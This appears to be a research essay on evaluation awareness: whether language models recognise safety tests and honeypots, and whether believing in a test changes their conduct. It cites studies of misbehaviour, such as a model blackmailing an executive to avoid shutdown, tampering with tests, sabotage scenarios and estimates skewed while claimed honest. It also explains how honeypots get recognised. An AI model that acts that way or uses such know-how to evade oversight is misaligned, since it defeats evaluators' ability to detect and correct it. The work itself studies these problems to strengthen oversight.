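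That rule makes a high rate easy to reach. If the oracle wrongly mentioned evaluation for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 64% of runs would count as aware even if the model never suspected a test. Donnelly and colleagues' poor results with activation oracles are another reason for caution, although their oracle answered a set question and Anthropic's wrote free-form descriptions. The test also covered only Opus 4.6, so it can't show that it had become more silent than Opus 4.5.

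Some of AISI's other findings fit the first reading. Opus 4.6 refused far fewer safety research tasks than Opus 4.5, and its stated reasons for refusing suggested less suspicion of the user's intent. A model that reasons less often about hidden motives may also reason less often about whether the user is real.

A model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it isn't necessarily hiding anything either. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, predicts that later Opus models will recognise tests better and mention them less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because some tests will be so obvious that the model doesn't need to write the thought out.

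The 2.3% figure describes Opus 4.6 in AISI's scenarios, and the model may voice its suspicions much more often in others. Apollo Research saw high levels of written awareness in preliminary tests on two checkpoints. It decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

Across AISI's three models, those better at pairwise labelling made fewer unprompted mentions of being tested. With only three models, two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in six by chance. The figures are also averages over a set of scenarios. An evaluator who knows that Opus 4.6 picks out 80% of AISI's simulations still doesn't know whether the model would doubt that the tampering scene is real while tidying the scripts.

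### Four models in a simulated laboratory

Souly and colleagues had earlier run a fuller version of these tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. They varied four features of each scenario: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research was on the tested model or another, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

The models were near chance at labelling ordinary coding tasks, but they rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use. The pre-release Opus 4.5 had the best pairwise score on the ordinary tasks, 62%.

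The researchers also searched the sabotage runs for any unprompted mention, even a hypothetical one, of a possible test or social engineering attack. When the models did not reason first, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. Reasoning raised both rates by a little over a third.

Labelling skill would not have predicted this difference. The two models separated sabotage runs from real use about equally well. Their labelling differed only in the pairwise test on ordinary tasks, where Opus 4.5 did better, yet it mentioned tests about half as often. Opus 4.1 fits the expected pattern better, since it was the weakest at picking out sabotage runs in pairs and generally mentioned tests less than the other two Claude models. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning and left the model out of the labelling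 tests.

Mention rates also differ between AISI's own studies. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 26.5% here and 11.4% in the later comparison with Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.5's was 12.7% and then 11.0%, so the gap between the two models fell from nearly 14 points to less than half a point. Results from asking models directly differed too. Souly and colleagues describe the rate at which models called sabotage runs evaluations as high, yet in the later tests Opus 4.5 recognised only 12.5% of single evaluations. The two rounds of testing may have used different tasks or different ways of counting, and the released Opus 4.5 is not identical to the pre-release version. Whatever the reason, evaluators can't assume that a model's mention rate or labelling score in one set of scenarios will hold in another.

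Opus 4.5 readily told sabotage runs from real use when asked, but when it was working on such tasks and wasn't asked, it rarely expressed disbelief that it was deployed inside Anthropic. It was less sure of this when the research concerned safety or the model itself.

When Souly and colleagues improved their simulation, labels and mentions of tests changed in the same direction. Sonnet 4.5 judged runs from the improved simulation to be less test-like than runs from ordinary Petri 74% of the time, and the models they tested mentioned tests significantly less often in it. However, they counted mentions only in the last branch of each run, so part of the drop may have occurred because the improved simulation made it easier for the auditor to find a branch in which the model didn't mention tests.

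None of this could show whether labelling skill predicts sabotage, because the researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Most of the automated grader's false alarms were cases where a model had a reasonable justification for less-than-ideal work. If every model's sabotage rate is 0%, strong and weak labellers have the same outcome, and no correlation can be calculated.

Refusals did vary, but more with the purpose of the research than with the models' suspicion. Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious when the research was on the model itself, but its overall refusal rate was no different. Evaluators who used refusals as a substitute for sabotage would have missed this change in suspicion.

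If no model misbehaves, the scenarios can be adjusted until some do, but *Propensity Inference* warns that this can make later comparisons circular. The paper collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings with an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. The first versions of these settings typically produced no cases, so the researchers had to adjust them.

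Suppose evaluators write 20 versions of the tampering scene, and the model's true tampering rate is 5% in each. If they run each version 20 times, there is about a 79% chance that the model will tamper in three or more runs of at least one version, an observed rate of at least 15%. If they then add an obvious sign of a test to that version and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5% even if the sign has no effect, and they may conclude that the model behaved better because it recognised the test. *Propensity Inference* reduced this risk by checking adjustments on randomly chosen models and configurations, to avoid tuning a scenario to one case.

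### Thirty-seven open-weight models

Nayan and colleagues gathered results for a larger group of 37 open-weight models on six measures related to evaluation awareness. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures, each based on 32 to 36 models, only one was significant. Models that were better at labelling chat transcripts tended to be less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

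If the 15 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result at the usual 5% level in about half of such studies. This correlation is too strong for that explanation, because one this strong would appear less than 0.1% of the time if there were no relationship. The other 14 correlations could still reflect weak relationships, because in a sample of about 34 models a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.34 in either direction to count as significant.

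To measure the effect of framing, the researchers gave 35 models 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Each model received every request in its original form and in four other framings, including one that stated the situation was real and one that stated a grader would assess the response. The table shows the average share of requests the models complied with, first as judged by an AI and then by a simple keyword rule.

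| Framing | AI judge | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

Across the 140 combinations of a model and an added framing, the AI judge found 21 significant effects and the keyword rule found one. Nayan and colleagues don't state which method produced the framing scores in the correlation of −0.79. They report results from both, but list as a limitation that their behavioural effect sizes rely primarily on a heuristic judge, which suggests they used the keyword rule. If so, the correlation may depend on small differences in the answers' wording that the rule picked up, and the analysis would need repeating with the AI judge before anyone relied on it.

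A common cause might also explain the correlation. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raised the labelling AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, and it often also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The correlation was still −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, and −0.77 after controlling for model size, so neither size nor whether a model was tuned accounts for it. But some models are tuned more thoroughly than others, which could make them both better at labelling and more consistent in refusing harmful requests.

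Even if the correlation is sound, resisting a framing is very different from believing a honeypot is real. In the framing test, the prompt includes a sentence describing the kind of situation the model is in. In the tampering scene, the agent has to work this out from tidy files and a gap in the logging, if it considers the question at all. A model may resist the framing because it doesn't believe the sentence or because it refuses such requests in any setting, and it gets the same score either way. The user also suggests the harmful idea in the framing test, whereas an agent in a honeypot would have to act against the user's wishes on its own initiative.

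The framings don't separate belief in a test from belief in real use either. According to the AI judge, models complied less often both when told the situation was real and when told a grader would assess them. If their behaviour had depended mainly on whether they thought they were being tested, the two statements would probably have had opposite effects. Both may instead have made the models more careful.

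The correlation does not show that strong labellers change their conduct least between honeypots and real use, because none of the framing test's prompts offered a model an apparently unwatched opportunity. If that relationship were established, evaluators could worry less about a high labelling score. The study does show that a single labelling score is a poor stand-in for the other things researchers call evaluation awareness. It does not show which of two honeypots a given model would find more credible.

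### More realistic coding audits

To test this, evaluators need to keep the model fixed and vary the scenario. Kissane and colleagues did so in the audits where real system prompts, tools and codebases raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. They also checked whether Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, became more or less likely to hack the impossible coding task.

Each condition had 50 audits. A separate Sonnet 4.5 judge looked for cases where the model went against the user's instructions by tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected values. It did not count cases where the user had given permission, applied pressure or sent ambiguous messages. The rate of reward hacking did not differ significantly between the ordinary audits and the more realistic ones.

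With 50 audits per condition, the study could have missed a sizeable effect. If the judge had flagged ten audits (20%) in each of two conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −16 to +16 percentage points. The study would probably have missed a rise from 20% to 30%. The true uncertainty is larger because audits of the same scenario resemble one another.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for frequent reward hacking. Realism improved by a similar amount, and reward hacking rose slightly, though the error bars were wide. Reward hacking would be expected to rise if the model had held back in the less realistic audits because it suspected a test, but the result is too uncertain to show that it did. Kissane and colleagues call the whole comparison preliminary and say the results might vary greatly with the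 model, the task and the degree of realism. Even the improved audits lost about two thirds of their comparisons with real transcripts, so the model may have had enough clues to recognise a test in every condition.

Reward hacking may also be a poor guide to sabotage. A model that edits a failing test is often taking a shortcut to finish the job, and the user can see the edit, so the model may have no reason to behave differently when watched. The agent in the tampering scene would have to want the experiment to fail and expect nobody to find out. The audits show that labels can change a lot without a large change in conduct, at least for this model and this kind of misconduct. It is still unknown whether a more believable tampering scene would produce more tampering.

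The audits give more reason to think that labels track unprompted awareness. As the audits became harder to tell from real use, Sonnet 4.5 also voiced less suspicion during them, as did the models in Souly and colleagues' improved simulation. In both studies, labels and mentions pointed to the same version of a scenario as more realistic, although they had differed on which models were more aware. This gives some support for using labels to compare two drafts of the same honeypot. But the agreement is between averages over many runs, so it doesn't show that the model had no suspicions in the particular runs a judge finds convincing.

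This agreement can break down when evaluators concentrate on removing written suspicion. Kissane and colleagues tried telling the auditor to go back and rewrite its message whenever the model under test wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Across about 111 scenarios, this reduced the written suspicion in the final branches, but they abandoned the approach. Igor Ivanov, who develops alignment evaluations, found that Petri's measures against evaluation awareness work quite well on what models write unprompted, but that models still label the transcripts as evaluations when asked. He thinks the developers optimised against written awareness and left unwritten awareness in place.

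### Making a scenario less realistic

Evaluators can also start with a convincing scenario and add signs that it is a test. Ivanov did this with an alignment benchmark he describes as highly realistic, and he reports in a comment on another researcher's work that making it less realistic did not change the models' behaviour. The comment does not include the number of runs, the size of the change in realism or the rate of misbehaviour.

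The benchmark is probably LURE or a closely related one. Ivanov and Africa (2026) describe LURE as a set of evaluations for scheming, sabotage of AI safety work and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. They measure realism by combining a scan for written signs that a model thinks it is being evaluated with a judge model's estimate of how likely a record is to come from an evaluation. By that measure, LURE's scenarios are much harder to distinguish from deployment than widely used benchmarks are, and they can approach the realism of real conversations. LURE is a good starting point for such a test because its scenarios have plenty of realism to remove.

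A lack of change is hard to interpret without the missing figures. In any pair of matched scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour stays the same if the model never misbehaves or if it believes both versions equally often. If the models rarely misbehaved in the realistic version, Ivanov's result is weak evidence about whether realism matters. If they misbehaved often, and continued to in a scene they plainly labelled as a test, it would be good evidence that recognising the test didn't stop them.

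Evaluators need to know which clues a model relies on to tell whether a degraded scenario is less credible to it, and asking the model may not help. Ivanov has noticed that when he shows a model the same evaluation prompt twice and asks what suggests it is a test, the model cites completely different signs the second time. An earlier post, *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, found that edits to a set of scheming scenarios made them only modestly more realistic to Claude. It explains that small changes to the prompt leave deep features of style and structure in place. If so, adding one more clue to a scenario that already has many may not make the model much more likely to recognise the test.

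Ivanov mentions that another paper made a similar change and did find an effect. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports a result of that kind, though it made prompts more realistic rather than less. It used a linear probe to score the realism of 371 role-playing prompts, then rewrote them to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, which raised the average probe score by 30%. A judge model compared the answers to the two versions and found that refusals rose by 12.82% and deception fell, with the largest drop, 29.11%, in Claude 4.1 Opus. The changes in behaviour were statistically significant and correlated with the size of the increase in probe scores.

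Evaluators would like to have a correlation like that for labels, since it links a measure of realism to a change in behaviour. But the measure came from a probe of the models' activations, and a model's answer to a direct question may differ from it. The change in behaviour was also the opposite of the usual worry about honeypots, which is that a scheming model will behave better when a scene looks like a test. These models were more deceptive in the versions that looked like tests. They may have taken the original role-playing prompts, but not the rewritten ones, as an invitation to play a deceptive character. If so, the rewriting changed what the user seemed to want as well as how real the scene looked. A more realistic version of the tampering scene could therefore produce less misconduct than an artificial one, even if the model never tries to look good for evaluators.

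### Tests built from real traffic

Evaluators can avoid much of this rewriting by starting from real material. In a production evaluation, a model writes new responses to conversations from actual use. Kissane and colleagues ran a small test with a similar design, using real harmful requests, and two Claude models voiced suspicion in only about 1% of replies.

Low rates of voiced suspicion can be read in the same two ways as Opus 4.6's 2.3%, but here the design gives some reassurance. If the model is given the same words that a real user sent, its suspicion in the test should be close to its suspicion in deployment, whether that is high or low. This makes the results more representative for behaviour that already occurs in ordinary conversations, such as misleading a user about whether a task is finished.

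Replaying real conversations helps less with a honeypot. Real traffic may contain no case in which an agent finds an unmonitored script that controls a safety experiment, so evaluators would have to add one. The agent may also issue a command that nobody ran in the original session, and from then on the evaluators must simulate the output. A low rate of awareness in replayed conversations therefore doesn't show that the rate would be low in the tampering scene, where the evaluators had to invent the parts most likely to arouse suspicion.

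## Whether believing in a test changes what a model does

Even if something in the tampering scene gives it away, a clean run is misleading only if the coding agent acts differently in what it takes for a test. The calculations so far assumed an extreme difference, with a misaligned agent that tampers with probability *d* in a scene it treats as real and never in one it takes for a test. To relax this, let *e* be the chance that it tampers in what it takes for a test. If it treats the honeypot as real with probability *q*, the share of runs in which it tampers is

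*qd* + (1 − *q*)*e*

The difference *d* − *e* is the effect of belief on conduct. If it is zero, *q* drops out of the formula, and the agent tampers equally often however fake the scene looks. Evaluators can then learn about the agent's goals from a honeypot even if the agent doesn't believe the scene is real, so a high labelling score is little cause for concern. But they can't infer from the agent's conduct how credible the honeypot was.

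The table uses the earlier invented case, in which evaluators start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the agent is misaligned, *d* is 80%, and the agent treats the honeypot as real 10% of the time.

| Chance of tampering in what it takes for a test (*e*) | Suspicion after one clean run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 80% | 5% |

A barely credible honeypot is almost useless in the first row but quite informative in the last. *e* could even be higher than *d* if the agent sees tests as games in which nobody gets hurt.

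### Runs that differ in stated belief

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provides evidence that believing in a test changes what a model does. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 handled a simulated company's email. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

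This gap of almost 49 points isn't necessarily the effect of belief, because the researchers did not control what the model believed in each run. Suppose half the runs are careful and half are hasty, and belief has no effect on blackmail in either kind. In careful runs, the model calls the scene a test 90% of the time and blackmails 5% of the time. In hasty runs, it calls the scene real 90% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time. Blackmail would then occur in 54.5% of the runs where the model called the scene real and 10.5% of the runs where it called the scene a test. An inclination to blackmail could also come first and lead the model to conclude that the threat to its existence is real.

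The instruction to consider whether the scenario is a test further complicates the 2025 comparison, because an agent in an ordinary honeypot may never raise the question. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it ran on agentic misalignment scenarios voiced almost no awareness of being tested. Removing instructions to reflect on their own situation eliminated voiced awareness even in capable models. The prompt in the 2025 comparison may therefore have helped to produce the beliefs it recorded.

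Comparisons between models have similar problems. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and AISI, examined refusals by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. Donnelly and colleagues write that, across models, voiced awareness often correlates with safer behaviour. In a post, ram bharadwaj highlights an unusually well-matched pair, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which share a base model and training data and differ only in additional training. But extra training can change how readily a model refuses as well as how often it talks about tests, so a difference between the two models would not isolate the effect of belief.

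The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, an evaluation company in Singapore, ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment test on several Chinese models. According to the article, the models detected the test and adjusted their behaviour, and Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness. That score doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour was due to detection. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too.

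### Editing the model's reasoning

One way researchers do this is to edit the model's reasoning by inserting or deleting sentences about a test, then let the model continue from the edited text. The prompt stays the same, so differences between scenarios cannot explain the result.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) used this method in the anti-scheming study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Donnelly and colleagues report that both adding and removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models took covert actions, in which a model does something improper and hides it. This makes it more plausible that awareness of being tested explains part of the drop in misbehaviour after the anti-scheming training, as Apollo Research had conceded.

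Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar edits in open-weight reasoning models and looked at the models' answers. Donnelly and colleagues report that this study found small effects at most.

These findings are compatible. A model that thought it was being watched would have most reason to give up behavior like the covert action in a scheming test, while many of its ordinary answers would be the same either way. The models also differ, and one developer's training may tie a model's actions more closely to its written reasoning than another's does.

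Editing a model's written reasoning may not change what it believes. A small effect on behaviour therefore shows that the edited text matters little, but the belief could still matter a good deal. If researchers delete the sentence "this looks like a test" from the coding agent's reasoning, the tidy files and the gap in the logging are still in its context, and it can draw the same conclusion again without writing it down. If they insert the sentence into the reasoning of an agent that found the scene convincing, the agent may carry on without believing it.

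### Telling a model that it is in a test

An explicit notice is a stronger intervention. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used one in a study of whether a model's values bias its answers. Their main task asks for an estimate that is difficult to check, such as how many spots the world's giraffes have between them. The user also describes a bet, under which an estimate above a given threshold will send a donation to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In half the prompts the two causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's own median answer when nobody mentions a bet, so a model that ignores the bet should land on the good side about half the time. If *p* is the share of answers that do, then

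bias = 2(*p* − 0.5)

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a bias of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16. The Claude models often revised a figure step by step until it crossed the threshold, while saying their estimate was honest.

The researchers then added an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". Bias fell in almost every model. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now favoured the bad cause more often than not.

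Betley and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden awareness of the test was not causing the bias, because telling the models about the test should have made no difference if they already knew. This argument counts against a settled belief that they were being tested, but a model that thought there was a 40% chance of a test could also change its answer when a notice made it nearly certain. Most models rarely said they suspected a test, although Kimi and Qwen models did so in a significant share of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 clearly mentioned a test in its raw reasoning in 5.1% of runs, and in the summaries that ordinary users see in 2.6%. However, most models recognised the note about the bet as an attempt to manipulate them.

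The notice may also have affected more than the models' beliefs, because telling a model that someone will examine its behaviour reminds it to be careful with the estimate. Two other results suggest that a reminder alone can reduce bias. Bias often fell greatly when the researchers gave Claude models the system prompt from Anthropic's ordinary chat service, which, if anything, suggests real use. In a separate task, coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different AI models, and an instruction to grade fairly removed the bias of Anthropic's agent but not of OpenAI's. Gemini's negative bias looks more like overcorrection by a model that had worked out which error the test was meant to detect. A simple return to honest estimation would not easily explain it.

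Nayan and colleagues tried a milder cue on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They gave it 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task as real and as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical versions, and reasoning that mentioned an evaluation rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Hypothetical framing removes a task's apparent consequences, but it doesn't necessarily signal a test, since real users can ask hypothetical questions too. The model became slightly less cautious under this framing, whereas Gemini and Claude had become more scrupulous when told of a test.

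The effects also vary widely within that study. Across the 35 models in its test of harmful requests, a hypothetical framing did not change average compliance, but it raised Qwen2-7B's by 30.1 points. Telling models that the situation was real, or that a grader would assess the answer, lowered compliance by up to 44.3 points in individual models. An average across models can hide effects large enough to worry an evaluator.

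### Steering the activations

Notices and edited reasoning give the model text about a test. Steering changes the model's activations instead, so it can affect the model's recognition of a test even when the model never expresses that recognition.

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open-weight reasoning models to be more or less aware of being tested. They suggest that a model that is aware of a test might try to pass it, or might comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the effects on safety-relevant behaviour differed between models in size and direction.

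Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints to its code during evaluations, then steered it to act as if it were deployed. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* that this steering reduced the habit even when the prompt still contained a sign of a test. Steering can therefore override a visible clue in a model whose behaviour is known to depend on recognising tests. The result can't show that ordinary models have this dependence, because the researchers had trained it into this one.

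The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a steering experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found internal features, activation patterns linked to particular concepts, that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Some concerned fake or suspicious content. Suppressing these made the model talk about tests much less and increased its misaligned behaviour towards the level of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The speaker thinks this is what one would expect if the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests.

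Another explanation is that steering dulls the model's sense that content is suspicious, which it needs to notice a user's bad intentions. The model may then behave worse in both tests and real use, even if steering doesn't change whether it thinks it is being watched.

Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers while it answered 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, or about 15 requests, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Steering in random directions had no such effect. For this model and these requests, the activation pattern associated with tests made behaviour less safe.

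Llama behaved worse when it suspected a test, the opposite of what an evaluator might assume. But this result concerns compliance with a user's harmful request, and the coding agent in the tampering scene receives no such request.

### Neurons that serve both suspicion and refusal

Steering experiments leave open whether a direction changes a model's behavior by changing what it believes about the test, because the same direction might also affect refusal directly. Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that tends to mention tests and to refuse more when it does.

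They began with reasoning in which the model had said it was being tested. For each neuron, a single unit in the model's layers, they compared its activation in the sentences that mentioned the test with its activation elsewhere in the same reasoning. If the two averages are *μ*₁ and *μ*₀, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation, the neuron's score is

(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*s*

They took the 5,000 neurons with the largest scores and held each at its average value for ordinary sentences while the model worked. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs before this change and in at most 1.4% after it. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons at their averages had little effect. Performance on tests of general ability did not change.

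QwQ-32B also refused less often, including in runs where it had never mentioned a test, so the drop does not prove that belief in a test had been causing the refusals. Feng and colleagues estimate that the disappearance of the written remarks about a test explains only 4–10% of the drop.

A possible explanation lies in the words that each neuron makes the model more likely to produce, which the researchers could identify. One neuron promoted "test" and "testing", another "refuse" and "avoid", and a third "probe", "test" and "careful". The set therefore carried both the suspicion of a test and a disposition to refuse.

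To see how much this overlap mattered, they repeated the intervention but left its effect on refusal out. Let *Δ* be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and let *r* be a direction of length 1 that promotes refusal. The adjusted change is

*Δ* − (*Δ*·*r*)*r*

This removes only the part of the change that lies along *r*. The model still hardly mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned. So about half of the drop in refusals that a simpler experiment would have attributed to awareness came from interfering with refusal directly.

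Unspoken awareness may account for some of the rest. A probe for test-related activation also gave lower scores after the intervention, even before the model began to reason. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the score by 1.98, while fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons, regardless of which ones, and the probe might be measuring something other than awareness.

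The study gives evaluators a reason to discount steering results, including the one from Sonnet 4.5, until someone checks whether the steered direction overlaps with refusal or caution. It doesn't rule out an effect of awareness. If training has led a model to use the same neurons for suspicion and caution, a test that makes the model suspicious may also make it cautious, and it will then look safer than it would in a setting that triggers neither.

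### Teaching a model how tests work

Researchers can change a model's general knowledge of evaluations as well as its belief about a particular scene. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. Donnelly and colleagues report the conclusion that such knowledge may make models safer on benchmarks even when they never voice awareness of a test.

That would be a problem for evaluators who scan reasoning for suspicious remarks, because the test could affect the model's behaviour without the model mentioning it in its reasoning. But documents about evaluations also describe what evaluators count as good behaviour. If a model learned from them to refuse dangerous requests everywhere, its higher score would reflect a real improvement. That improvement would also appear in situations that look like real use, where a model that behaves better only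 when it recognises a test would show no change.

Both kinds of learning could affect what an agent does in the tampering scene. An agent that has read about honeypots may recognise an unlogged directory and a convenient single line as typical of their design. Or it may have learned that agents shouldn't tamper with training scripts.

### Why the results disagree

The studies moved belief by very different amounts. If an intervention changes the chance that a model treats a scene as real from *q*₁ to *q*₂, its conduct should change by

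(*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*d* − *e*)

Suppose the effect of belief, *d* − *e*, is 50 percentage points. An edit that changes what the model believes in 4% of runs would then change the rate of the behaviour by two points, which most experiments would miss. A notice that cuts the share of runs in which the model believes the scene is real from 90% to 5% would change the rate by 42.5 points. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found and the large ones that Betley and colleagues found could therefore come from models whose behaviour depends equally on whether they believe they are being tested.

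A notice can also create a belief that the model would never have formed from the clues in the scene. The giraffe experiment shows what models do once they are told they are in a test, but not whether any of them would have reached that conclusion alone. If the coding agent stopped tampering after such a notice, an evaluator would learn that *d* − *e* is large for this agent, but the agent might still have found the original scene convincing.

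The direction of the effect may change with what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. The model sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. Under every steering condition tried, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote the first than when it wrote the second. The runs compared may again differ in other ways, but the result shows how a single measure of awareness could combine opposite tendencies. Suppose a model complies 70% of the time when it suspects a test of ability and 30% when it suspects a test of safety. If steering makes it suspicious in every run, and four fifths of those suspicions concern ability, it complies 62% of the time. If four fifths concern safety, it complies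 38% of the time. Awareness would be equally common in both experiments, but researchers could draw opposite conclusions about its effect.

The outcome being measured also matters. Refusing a harmful request does little to hurt a model's result in a safety test but may hurt it in a helpfulness test. A model has an incentive to hide covert misconduct from almost any evaluator. Results about refusal are therefore poor estimates of *d* − *e* for sabotage and may even have the wrong sign.

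Some interventions may also change a model's suspicion without crossing the threshold at which it holds back, and these will have no visible effect.

### The results closest to a honeypot

Most of these experiments measured whether a model would help a user do something harmful, whereas a honeypot tests for misconduct that nobody requested and that the model would usually hide.

The edits by Schoen and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves and measured conduct that the models concealed. In the blackmail comparison, the model also chose to do harm, and the gap is far larger than most, but the researchers did not control the model's stated belief. Blackmail is also visible to its victim, so the model may have weighed the chance of being caught quite differently from an agent that deletes one line in an unlogged directory. The Sonnet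 4.5 experiment measured misaligned behaviour in a leading model, but it is unclear what else the steering changed.

The giraffe task resembles a honeypot more than its subject suggests. The models shifted their estimates without being asked, Claude models often denied doing so, and telling the models about the test reduced the bias in almost all of them. But their motive was to help a good cause, and the prompt included no assurance that nobody was watching. It would be a mistake to assume the effect would be the same size in an agent that wants a safety experiment to fail.

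These results give evaluators reason to think *d* − *e* could be large for a scheming model, but no basis for assuming a particular value. Evaluators cannot yet measure it in scenes like the tampering one, because Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage there that a change in belief could reduce.

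## How to validate labelling scores against honeypot credibility

Evaluators can test whether labels predict credibility before any model commits sabotage, but they need many honeypots to do it. Running the tampering scene 1,000 times would show precisely how credible that scene is, but it would add only one data point to the correlation. Each honeypot needs its own labelling score and credibility score, so the unit of the study is the honeypot, not the model or the run.

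Let *L*(*m*, *s*) now be the share of probe questions about honeypot *s* that model *m* answers with "deployment" (1 minus P(eval)). Let *C*(*m*, *s*) be the share of unprompted runs in which the model treats the honeypot as real when it makes its decision. A model's labels have predictive validity to the extent that honeypots with a higher *L* also have a higher *C*.

Researchers have already published many parts of such a study. Li and colleagues provide probe questions, Souly and colleagues provide a way to scan runs for disbelief, and *Propensity Inference* provides a preregistered design. Donnelly and colleagues report that EvalAwareBench, a different benchmark from EvalDetectBench, separates how recognisable an environment is from how likely a model is to act on that recognition. A validation study needs the same separation, because a model that recognises a honeypot and tampers anyway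 would otherwise look like one that believed it. Combining these parts to compare honeypots within one model is a new proposal, as are the rule for cutting transcripts and the use of trained saboteurs described later. No published study appears to have tried the whole design.

### Choosing the honeypots

Suppose evaluators write 20 stories, including the tampering scene, and make five versions of each. The stories should cover the main temptations that worry evaluators, such as copying weights or weakening oversight. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this content validity, meaning that the tasks represent all the important aspects of what a test is meant to measure.

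The versions should range from placeholder file names and suspiciously convenient tools to real codebases. They should also differ in how much harm the agent could do. If the realistic versions were all harmless and the artificial ones all dangerous, nobody could tell whether the labels reflected realism or danger. *Propensity Inference* avoided this by setting each of its 12 factors independently at random. Building scenes in which all 12 could vary sensibly was difficult, and the paper gives this as the main limit on how many environments it could include.

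An edit that seems important to evaluators may hardly affect the model. In the Claude 4.5 models, adding a conflict of goals or a threat to the AI, often over several paragraphs, at most doubled the odds that the model mentioned a test, which would raise a 10% rate to only 18%. Subtler changes, such as whether humans would review the AI's actions, had effects of similar size, which surprised the researchers. A pilot study would show which edits have an effect. Evaluators should then leave the pilot honeypots out of the main study, since keeping the ones where labels and runs agreed by chance would inflate the measured agreement.

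### Fixing the criterion beforehand

Before the main runs, evaluators should register which sign of disbelief they will count and at which step. Trying ten unrelated signs afterwards would give about a 40% chance that at least one correlated significantly with the labels by luck. Whoever scores the runs should not see the labels.

Evaluators can measure a honeypot's credibility by the share of runs in which the model writes no doubt about the scene before its decision. This requires the model's full reasoning, and *Propensity Inference* limited its analysis of unprompted awareness to models whose reasoning was consistently available. Even with full reasoning, this measure can rank honeypots in the wrong order, because a model may not write down its doubts. Suppose a model recognises one honeypot as a test in 80% of runs but writes this down in only a tenth of those, perhaps because it is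 too obvious to mention. It recognises another in 20% of runs and writes it down in half of those. The first honeypot would score 92% for credibility and the second 90%, although the model believed the first far less often. Evaluators therefore need a second criterion that doesn't depend on what the model writes, such as the change in its behaviour between matched scenarios, at least for models that misbehave often enough.

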